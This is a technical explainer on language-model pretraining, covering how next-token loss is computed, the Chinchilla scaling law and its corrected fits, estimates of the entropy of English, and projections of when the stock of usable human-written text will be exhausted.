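# Next-token pretraining on human text: data supply, learning signal and the limits of scaling

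## How next-token training works and why it needs so much text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers build one mainly by pretraining, in which they run an enormous quantity of text through the network and, after each prediction, adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. They use natural text, which people wrote for their own purposes, such as web pages, books, news, forum posts and computer code. Later training on instructions and on tasks with checkable answers turns the model into a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, but most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from pretraining.

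Next-token training needs no hand labelling, but the amount of text it needs grows with the computing power used, and the stock of natural text is finite. These requirements follow from what a single training step does and from a formula that researchers have fitted to hundreds of training runs.

### One training step

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token is usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The standard method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters and keeps merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and averages about 4.57 bytes of English per token, as Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues report in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026).

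*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example in which a model predicts the next token after "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the document continues "all the fish", the textbook's model assigns 0.77 to "the" after "all", and we assume a probability of 0.05 for "fish". The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a badly wrong one.

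| True next token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Bytes, with the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 4 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 4 |
| fish | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 | 5 |
| Total | | 4.08 | 5.88 | 13 |

Nats come from the natural logarithm and bits from the logarithm to base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Training uses the loss to correct the network. The network's last layer produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the true token. At the first position, the update therefore pushes the score of "all" up with a strength of 0.56 and pushes "the", "your" and "that" down with strengths of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Backpropagation works back through the network to calculate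 how the loss changes with each parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). These slopes form the gradient, which the training program uses to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, about half a million predictions per step, and typically took 250,000 steps.

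The strength of the push depends on how wrong the model was. It is 0.95 for "fish" and only 0.23 for "the". As a model improves, it predicts more of its text as well as it predicted "the", so a typical token changes the parameters less than it did early in training. However, a surprising token doesn't always contain something the model can learn. The phrase ending in "fish" is the title of a Douglas Adams book, and a model that has seen the title often enough will give "fish" a probability close to 1, so training can remove most of those three nats of loss. The next digit of a stranger's phone number is also surprising, but no amount of other text will make it easier to predict.

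### Labels at no cost, and how to read the loss

Next-token training takes its labels from the document itself, whereas older supervised learning needed people to label each example by hand, such as by marking a review as positive or negative. Lecture slides from Waterloo NLP, a university course, describe the text itself as the supervision, which is why researchers call the method self-supervised. Every position after the first is a labelled example, so a document of 1,000 tokens yields 999 of them. The transformer, the usual architecture, computes all 999 predictions in one pass.

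Next-token prediction can teach a model many things. Jurafsky and Martin give sentences where predicting the last word depends on knowing that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, or that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. They also show how a model may learn a bias, such as associating professors with men, from text like "The professor said that he". A model that predicts well can also answer questions, because a question followed by "A:" is text to continue. Since every training example comes from the text itself, the amount of text limits the number of new examples.

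Researchers judge a model by its average loss on text held out from training. In the example that average is 1.36 nats per token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, here 3.9, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about four equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, since a longer token carries more text and is harder to guess. Dividing the total loss in bits by the number of bytes removes most of that problem, and the example comes to 5.88/13, or 0.45 bits per byte. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues describe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), reaches 0.86 bits per byte on comments from the forum Hacker News, 0.67 on general web pages and 0.34 on code from GitHub, which is more repetitive than forum comments.

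Two more units matter for what follows. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is a count of them. Kaplan and colleagues derive the count simply. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP per token. Working out the gradient costs about twice as much again. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens the total is

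$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues compared this with a full operation-by-operation count and found the two within 10% of each other.

### The scaling law and its history

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along smooth power laws as they raised model size, data or compute, so they could use small runs to forecast the loss of large ones. They recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Much of the field did something similar. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

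Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how update steps shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule throughout and read off losses partway, but a long run stopped early does worse than a run whose schedule was planned for that shorter length. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller. To test the new rule, DeepMind used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

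The formula behind the rule is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*L* is the loss in nats per token. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because the preceding text never fully determines what comes next. The second term is the extra loss from using a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Researchers fit the constants *A*, *B*, α and β to the results of training runs.

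The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a plot in the original paper and refitted the curve. The published version did not describe the data well, and it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20 and DeepMind's two other estimation methods agreed with 20. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed, and rounding made things worse. The corrected fit is

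$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

It brings the ratio back to around 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found another problem, this time in how DeepMind had counted parameters, with discrepancies of up to 15.2%. That also left the ratio roughly unchanged.

The need for text appears in the last term, which is 0.085 nats at 1 trillion tokens, 0.037 at 10 trillion and 0.016 at 100 trillion. Each tenfold increase in text removes a little more than half of what remained. Differences this small can still matter. Chinchilla beat Gopher by only 0.024 bits per byte on web pages, or about 0.08 nats per token at 4.57 bytes per token, yet it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

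### How much text a run calls for

For a fixed compute budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The change takes α per cent off the second term and adds β per cent to the third, so the best split is the one where the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Put that together with *C* = 6*ND* and the best *D* grows as *C* to the power α/(α+β). With the corrected exponents this is 0.49, and the fit cannot distinguish it from one half. So compute-optimal data, the amount that gives the lowest loss for the compute spent, grows roughly with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text. If the ratio stays at 20 tokens per parameter, then

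$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}.$$

For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives 18 trillion tokens and a model of about 910 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' own projection is close, at 21.2 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model trained with 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Solving the corrected fit without rounding the exponent to one half gives 16 trillion tokens rather than 18 trillion; the faulty constants would have given 39 trillion. The ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text and the tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained nearly a thousand models with tokens of different lengths and found that bytes per parameter stays stable, at about 60. At Llama 3's token length, that is 13 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens for this run. The token count scales with the square root of the ratio, so a twofold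 error in the ratio changes the count by only a factor of 1.4. A range of 15 to 20 trillion seems fair, though the fitted models were far smaller than the one in the example.

Kaplan's rule, from OpenAI, requires far less text than DeepMind's. Scaling GPT-3's 300 billion tokens up to 10²⁶ FLOP with Kaplan's exponent gives 1.4 trillion tokens. A shortage of text therefore looks much nearer under DeepMind's rule.

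In practice developers use even more text than the 20-to-1 rule calls for. That ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use will train a smaller model for longer, which is called overtraining. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B of 2024 was trained on about 96 tokens per parameter, according to *training tokens per parameter*, a table from the AI research group Epoch AI. By August 2025 recent models with downloadable weights were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or some 400 tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which counts only the parameters active for any one token. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that ratio means training a model of about 200 billion parameters on 82 trillion tokens. The model would be about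 a fifth of the optimal size and need more than four times as much text, but on the corrected fit its loss would be only 0.01 nats worse.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a model trains on each piece of text only once. *D* is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats, so the formula gives the same loss for a trillion different tokens as for ten passes over 100 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of less than one epoch, so they had no evidence on repetition, although the final Chinchilla run went through its small Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) identify this assumption as the law's main weakness when text is scarce, and fit a different formula for repeated data.

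Gains from adding text could therefore end for either of two reasons. Developers might run out of text, depending on how much people have written, how much of that is fit to use and how fast training runs grow. Or there might be little left to learn from text. The third term of the formula would then be close to zero, and further tokens would mostly repeat patterns that the model already predicts or add noise that no model could predict. A newly found archive would postpone a shortage of text, but it might help very little if the model had already learned most of what is predictable in text.

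## Theory: how much a model can learn from each token

A model's loss has two parts. One comes from the text, which is never fully predictable, and the other comes from the model, whose probabilities are never quite right. Training can remove only the second part. Suppose that after some phrase the next token is "rain" half the time and "snow" or "wind" a quarter of the time each, while the model gives "rain" and "snow" a quarter each and "wind" a half. A perfect predictor would average 1.5 bits of loss at this point, and the model averages 1.75. If *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's, then in general

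$$-\sum p\log q \;=\; -\sum p\log p \;+\; \sum p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, 1.5 bits in the example. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, 0.25 bits here, and is the only part that is learning signal. It is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

The model learns nothing from entropy because the updates it causes cancel out. While the model's probabilities are still wrong, the average update over many occurrences of the phrase is +0.25 for the score of "rain", −0.25 for "wind" and zero for "snow". Once all three probabilities are right, each occurrence still changes the scores, but the changes average to zero. The update for "rain", for example, is +0.5 when it comes next and −0.5 when it doesn't, and each happens half the time. The remaining 1.5 bits therefore only add noise to training.

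The true probabilities depend on how much of the preceding text a predictor can see. Someone who has read the previous page can often guess a word that would surprise someone who has read only the previous sentence. Any figure for the entropy of text therefore applies only to a given amount of preceding text, and the entropy falls as that amount grows.

### Guessing games and the entropy of English

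The true probabilities of English text are unknown, so researchers estimate its entropy from how well a person or a program predicts it. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, began with tables of letter frequencies. Twenty-seven equally likely symbols (26 letters and the space) would carry 4.76 bits each. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter to 3.32, and knowing the previous two to 3.1. The tables did not cover longer sequences, so Shannon used the predictions of a person who had learned the longer patterns by speaking English.

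The subject guessed 100 samples of 15 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, one letter at a time, and kept guessing each letter until she got it right. She could consult a dictionary and the frequency tables. In a further test, she saw the preceding 100 letters of text each time. Her first guess in that test was right 80 times out of 100, and her second was right another 7 times.

Shannon then turned the guess counts into bits. Imagine an identical twin of the subject who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the numbers of guesses (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on), the twin could rebuild the passage, so these numbers hold all the information in the letters. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took *i* guesses, the entropy *F* of a letter satisfies

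$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i.$$

The sum on the right is the average number of bits needed to write down each guess number with a code based on how often each one occurs. The sum on the left is what the entropy would be if, at every point, the letters that could come next were all equally likely. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* computes the two bounds as 0.648 and 1.242 bits per letter for the 100-letter test. Shannon himself described the entropy as "of the order of one bit per letter".

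Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon's experiment had a single subject, his wife. They repeated it online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they observed was 1.41 bits per character, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave about 1.22. Cover and King (1978) showed in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* that, except in degenerate cases, bounds from guessing do not converge to the true entropy, however much data one collects. They had people bet on the next letter instead, which reveals how confident people are in each guess. According to Ren and colleagues, the estimates from their 12 subjects on the Jefferson biography ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits.

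The results of these experiments depended on the guessers' skill as well as on the predictability of English. The lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser, and the upper bound falls whenever someone finds a better predictor. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 0.67 bits per byte on web pages, about half the best human figures. The comparison is rough because the web pages include capitals, punctuation and a lot of boilerplate that Shannon's passages lacked. Still, it suggests that human guessing overstates the entropy by a wide margin, and a current model's loss may not be close to the entropy either.

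### Hilberg's hypothesis and long contexts

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg looked again at Shannon's figures and proposed that the uncertainty about the next character keeps falling as a power of the length of the preceding text. In a common modern form, the entropy of the next token given the previous *n* is

$$H_n \approx H_\infty + c\,n^{-\gamma}.$$

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. The estimates were 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple model-written stories, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Transformers and other types of model gave nearly the same curve, which suggests that γ depends on the text rather than the model.

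Summed over a whole passage, the excess $c\,n^{-\gamma}$ grows as $n^{1-\gamma}$, and so does the information that two adjacent passages share. With the Wikipedia value of $\gamma$, passages ten times as long share about 5.4 times as much information. In a source with a limited memory, such as a program that chooses each letter from the previous three, the shared information would soon level off.

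If the hypothesis holds, a longer context always helps, but halving the excess in Wikipedia articles takes about 14 times as much preceding text. Long documents would also contain learning signal that short ones lack, because a token deep in a book can depend on something hundreds of pages earlier. However, the experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and in the Wikipedia data the correlations between tokens already change slope at a distance of about 32 tokens.

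Hilberg's original formula had no $H_\infty$ term, so it implies that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as a text gets longer. The contexts in these experiments are too short to rule this out, though few people would expect it of real writing, which always brings in new facts.

### What ten times more text would add

An example shows how fast the data term of the Chinchilla law, $B/D^{\beta}$, shrinks. Suppose a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what the law recommends for 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten times as much text of the same kind then becomes available.

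The answer depends on whose constants one uses. Hoffmann and colleagues published rounded values. After publishing the first version of their refit, Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula again, to the 217 Chinchilla runs that used less than 10²¹ FLOP.

| Constants | *E* | β | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 150 trillion | Gain in nats |
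|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.285 | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.366 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 0.459 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The estimates of the gain differ by a factor of five, although they all come from the same family of training runs. The first two rows are the least reliable, because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Choosing between the other two is harder, because the last row leaves out the largest runs and all four estimates extrapolate far beyond the original models, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The most reasonable estimate is a gain of 0.01 to 0.02 nats.

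The reduction in loss from each additional token shrinks faster than the data term itself. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss is falling at a rate of 0.031 nats per trillion tokens when the model has seen 1 trillion tokens, and 0.0008 nats per trillion when it has seen 15 trillion, so each token then lowers the loss by about a fortieth as much.

### Rare skills in a small average

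A gain of 0.018 nats in average loss can reflect large improvements on a small share of tokens. Suppose that predicting one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, such as carrying out a calculation in three steps. A model without the skill gives the correct token a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 nats, and a model with it gives 90%, for a loss of 0.1. Learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens by 4.5 nats, but it lowers the average by only 0.00045 nats. A gain of 0.018 nats could therefore come from learning 40 such skills, or 4,000 skills that each affect one token in a million.

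The same gain could also come without any new skill. If the model gave every correct token a probability 1.8% higher, so that 0.500 became 0.509, the average loss would fall by 0.018 nats and hardly any user would notice. Only testing the skills directly can distinguish these cases.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues built a theory of scaling on the first possibility. In their quantization model, knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, that a model either has or lacks. As Cagnetta and colleagues summarize it, the loss follows a power law because the quanta follow Zipf's law, which means that a few are very common and most are rare. Words follow this law too. Shannon gives "the" a probability of 0.071 and "of" 0.034, and the *n*th most common word has a probability of roughly 0.1/*n*.

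The argument takes three steps. Rank the quanta by how often text calls for them, and let the *k*th one matter for a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to acquire a quantum, then *D* tokens are enough for the first *K* quanta, where *K* grows as $D^{1/(1+s)}$. The loss from all the rarer quanta that it still lacks is proportional to $K^{-s}$, which gives

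$$\text{excess loss} \;\propto\; D^{-s/(1+s)}.$$

This has the same form as the data term of the scaling law. Setting the exponent to 0.366 makes *s* about 0.58, and ten times as much text then yields 4.3 times as many quanta. On this theory, a model could learn most of the quanta it will ever learn while its loss barely fell, though each new quantum would be needed less often than the ones before it.

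The evidence for quanta is mixed. Researchers have proved that simplified systems, such as networks that store associations, behave this way. However, Barkeshli and others (2026), cited by Cagnetta and colleagues, found power-law scaling on artificial data with no power-law structure, including random walks on graphs. A smooth power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that a model learns skills one by one.

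### Predicting the exponent from the text

The quantization model explains why the loss might follow a power law, but researchers have to choose *s* to fit the observed curve. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent from two properties of the text that they can measure separately. They propose that more data lets a model use context from further back.

One of the two properties is γ, the rate at which uncertainty falls as the context grows. The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. Measuring it involves counting how often each pair of tokens occurs *n* places apart and subtracting the frequency expected by chance. The strongest remaining correlation falls as $n^{-b}$, with *b* equal to 0.88 for TinyStories and 0.94 for Wikipedia.

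A dataset of *D* tokens gives only a noisy estimate of these correlations, with errors that shrink as $D^{-1/2}$. A link between distant tokens becomes detectable only when it is stronger than the noise, so the longest usable context $n^*$ satisfies

$$(n^*)^{-b} \approx D^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad n^* \propto D^{1/(2b)}.$$

Within that distance, the theory assumes, the model soon learns to use the context well, and most of the remaining excess comes from context that it cannot yet use. Putting $n^*$ into Hilberg's formula gives

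$$L(D) - H_\infty \;\propto\; D^{-\gamma/(2b)}.$$

The predicted exponents are 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. To test these, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the error margins, over all 8 usable points for Wikipedia and up to 10 of the first 12 for TinyStories. They also checked the assumption about fast learning, using contexts of up to 12 tokens, and found that the model's errors fell faster than the overall loss.

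This is a stronger result than fitting a curve, because no constant could be adjusted to match the data. But it is a small-scale result, and the paper raises the open question of whether the same mechanism governs runs on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

The predicted exponents are also well below the 0.366 of the corrected Chinchilla fit. The gap may come partly from the different texts and partly from how each group treats the loss floor, *E*. The curves in Cagnetta and colleagues' tests show the total loss, whereas the Chinchilla exponent describes the loss after subtracting *E*. Subtracting a positive constant from a falling curve makes the remainder fall more steeply in proportion to its size.

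The two theories imply that different kinds of text would help most. If the remaining loss comes from rare skills, developers should add text on uncommon subjects. If it comes from distant context, they need more text in which distant passages depend on each other. On the Wikipedia figures, ten times as much data would make the usable context about 3.4 times as long. Both effects could operate at once, and neither theory rules out a model that learns more from the same data. Cagnetta and colleagues note that on artificial hierarchical data, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, can learn from less data than a transformer. Nobody knows whether any design has that advantage on real language.

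### Does human text cap a model at human ability?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the ability of the people who wrote the training text doesn't limit how capable a model can become, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. He describes the model's task as "harder than being an actual human". For example, anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, a scientist writes a results section after running the experiment, while the model has to predict the results without running it.

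*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* adds the example of chess games between copies of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. If such games appear on the web, a model lowers its loss by learning to predict Stockfish's moves, regardless of who typed them in. The post claims only that training on text written by people does not necessarily limit a model to human ability. It leaves open whether a language model can learn to play chess at Stockfish's level.

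Critics mostly accept this claim about the objective but question what training will achieve. One reader of Yudkowsky's post conceded that we can infer little about a particular system's loss from the lowest possible loss. A commenter on the Stockfish post argued that "extracting signal from noise is the hard part", and that models trained on chess moves alone had not reached strong human play.

The arithmetic of rare skills supports the critics. Suppose that one token in a billion is a six-digit prime factor that the model could work out. There are about 69,000 such primes, so a blind guess gives a loss of about 11 nats, and mastering the skill would lower the average loss by about one hundred-millionth of a nat. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain only 15,000 examples, scattered among tokens that push the parameters in other directions. Some hard skills also can't be learned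 gradually. For example, cryptographers design hash functions, which turn a message into a scrambled code, so that a partly correct method of reversing them does no better than guessing. A model may also have too little computation for the task. Yudkowsky notes that it gets a fixed number of steps per token to predict text that someone may have spent hours on.

The objective therefore still rewards abilities above the human level, but for many of them the reward is probably too small to matter. The exceptions would be outcomes that are common in text and become gradually easier to predict, such as a chess engine's moves, if the data included enough games.

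A model can also outperform the people who wrote its training text without learning from any superhuman text. Different people make different mistakes, and a model trained on all of them can average the mistakes out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the game records, one character at a time. The models were not given the board or the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strengths.

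The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choice. Suppose in some position six of ten players would find the best move and the other four would each make a different blunder. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 60% of the time, as often as the players do. Near zero, it plays the most common move every time, which amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model at temperature 1 can never outperform the best of the experts it learned from, while one at a low temperature sometimes can.

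In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The improvement came from a few decisive positions. The weakest model matched Stockfish's first choice on 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The moves in its training games varied less, so a vote had fewer individual errors to remove, and it cannot remove an error that most players share.

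The experiment refutes the simplest version of the cap, that a model can never outperform the best author in its data. It does not support the stronger claim that prediction leads to abilities no human has, because every move in the training data came from a human player and the models remained far below the best people. Zhang and colleagues say that the models averaged out errors and that they found no new kind of reasoning. A direct test would be to train a model on games played by an engine stronger than any person, and vary how rare those games are. Current commercial models cannot replace this test because their developers also train them with rewards.

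### The floor is a fitted number

How much more a model can learn from text depends on the irreducible loss *E*, which no one has measured. Researchers estimate it by fitting a formula with five constants, including *E*, to observed losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts from 4,500 combinations of the constants, adjusts each until the fit stops improving, and keeps the combination that best matches the observed losses. The fitted *E* is the loss left over after the two power laws account for as much as they can.

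The observed losses barely constrain that remainder. For a very large model trained on 300 billion tokens, the rounded constants from Hoffmann and colleagues imply a loss of 1.94 nats, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies 1.95. But more text could remove 0.25 nats of that loss according to the first fit, and only 0.13 according to the second. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their *E* at 0.03 nats, which is more than the reduction in loss their fit predicts from increasing the training data from 15 to 150 trillion tokens.

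A different formula would also change the estimate of the floor, *E*. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla exponents with a link between model size and data that resembles the one in Kaplan and colleagues' law. On a set of runs called Farseer, its formula had less than half the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting runs with more data. This is a reason to doubt Chinchilla's simple sum of three terms, and *E* has meaning only as part of that sum.

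Even a perfect fit would give the floor only for a particular mixture of text and a particular context length. At Llama 3's average of 4.57 bytes per token, an *E* of 1.82 nats is about 0.57 bits per byte, but Chinchilla's loss on computer code was already 0.34 bits per byte. If Hilberg was right, a longer context would lower the floor for every kind of text. So a model whose loss is close to *E* may have learned nearly all it can from its training mixture at that context length, and still have much to learn from other text or from the same text in longer pieces.

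## Measurement: how much human text exists and how fast it is being used

How much a model could still learn from other text depends on how much people have written and how much of that developers can get. The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper that was largely rewritten in 2024. The 2024 version compares the stock of public human-written text with the amount that the largest training runs use, and projects that the two amounts will be equal around 2028.

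### From web pages to tokens

Nobody has a complete list of the world's web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimate how many Google has indexed. They picked 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and measured the share of pages that contain each one in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. They then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

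The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. At 4 bytes per token, this gives

$$250\times10^{9}\ \text{pages}\times\frac{7{,}000\ \text{bytes per page}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}}\approx 440\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}.$$

The paper's own figure is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that draws each quantity from a range. The figure is higher than a calculation using 4 bytes per token would give, probably because the simulation's range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, lies mostly below 4.

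Common Crawl had collected pages from 75 billion distinct addresses, which comes to 130 trillion tokens. To estimate the size of the whole web, Villalobos and colleagues used the user statistics of large platforms and estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this figure by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens. That total includes social media posts and other text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web.

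### From raw text to usable text

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages, and training on it does little good. Villalobos and colleagues used two filtering studies from 2023 to decide how much to discount. In one, carefully filtered web text outperformed hand-curated collections, and the filtering step removed only about 30% of the data. In the other, the best results came from discarding 80% of a Common Crawl sample with ordinary filters and then discarding half of what remained. Adding the discarded text back did no more good than repeating the tenth that was left. From these results they judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable.

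They also counted repeated passes over the same text as if they multiplied the stock by up to five, because a model still learns something from a second or third pass.

Taking 20% as the middle of the quality range leaves about 100 trillion usable tokens. A repetition factor of about three then gives an effective stock of roughly 320 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimate 300 trillion in their summary on Epoch AI's website, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and about 400 trillion in the paper itself. The paper's figure is likely higher partly because it applies to the year when demand catches up with supply. A stock of 320 trillion tokens in 2024, growing at 5% a year, would reach about 390 trillion in 2028.

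Large training runs could already use most of the 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 82 trillion at the ratio of tokens to parameters now common among open-weight models.

### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The first extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0). At that rate, the largest datasets would grow from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 330 trillion in 2028.

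The second projection starts from compute. It converts a forecast of the largest training run in each year into tokens, using the square-root formula from the first section at 20 tokens per parameter. Forecast compute grows more slowly after about 2030, as spending and electricity supply start to limit it. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. In the combined projection, the largest training run would use the whole stock in 2028 at the median (80% interval 2026 to 2032), with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of compute. If developers overtrain by a factor of five, they use √5, or 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and the stock runs out about a year earlier.

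The compute forecast dates from 2022, and newer data now exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Data needs grow with the square root of compute, or 2.24 times a year. For a starting point, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 13 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. If that was the level at the start of 2024, and the stock *S* grows at a rate *g*, demand reaches the stock after

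$$t=\frac{\ln(S/13\ \text{trillion})}{\ln\!\left(\sqrt5/(1+g)\right)}\ \text{years}.$$

Villalobos and colleagues put *g* between 0 and 10% a year. The table gives the resulting dates for their central estimate of the effective stock and for both ends of its 90% interval.

| Effective stock in 2024 | Constant stock | Stock growing 10% a year | Constant stock, fivefold overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
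| 100 trillion tokens | mid-2026 | late 2026 | mid-2025 |
| 300 trillion tokens | late 2027 | mid-2028 | late 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | mid-2029 | early 2030 | mid-2028 |

A tenfold difference in the stock of text changes the date it runs out by only about three years, and finding twice as much text would postpone that date by about ten months, so errors in the page count matter less than they first appear to. Assumptions about demand can matter as much as estimates of the stock. At 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, which Epoch AI found among recent open-weight models, a constant stock of 300 trillion tokens would have run out in early 2026. However, Villalobos and colleagues note that the largest models tend to be less overtrained, because overtraining them costs so much.

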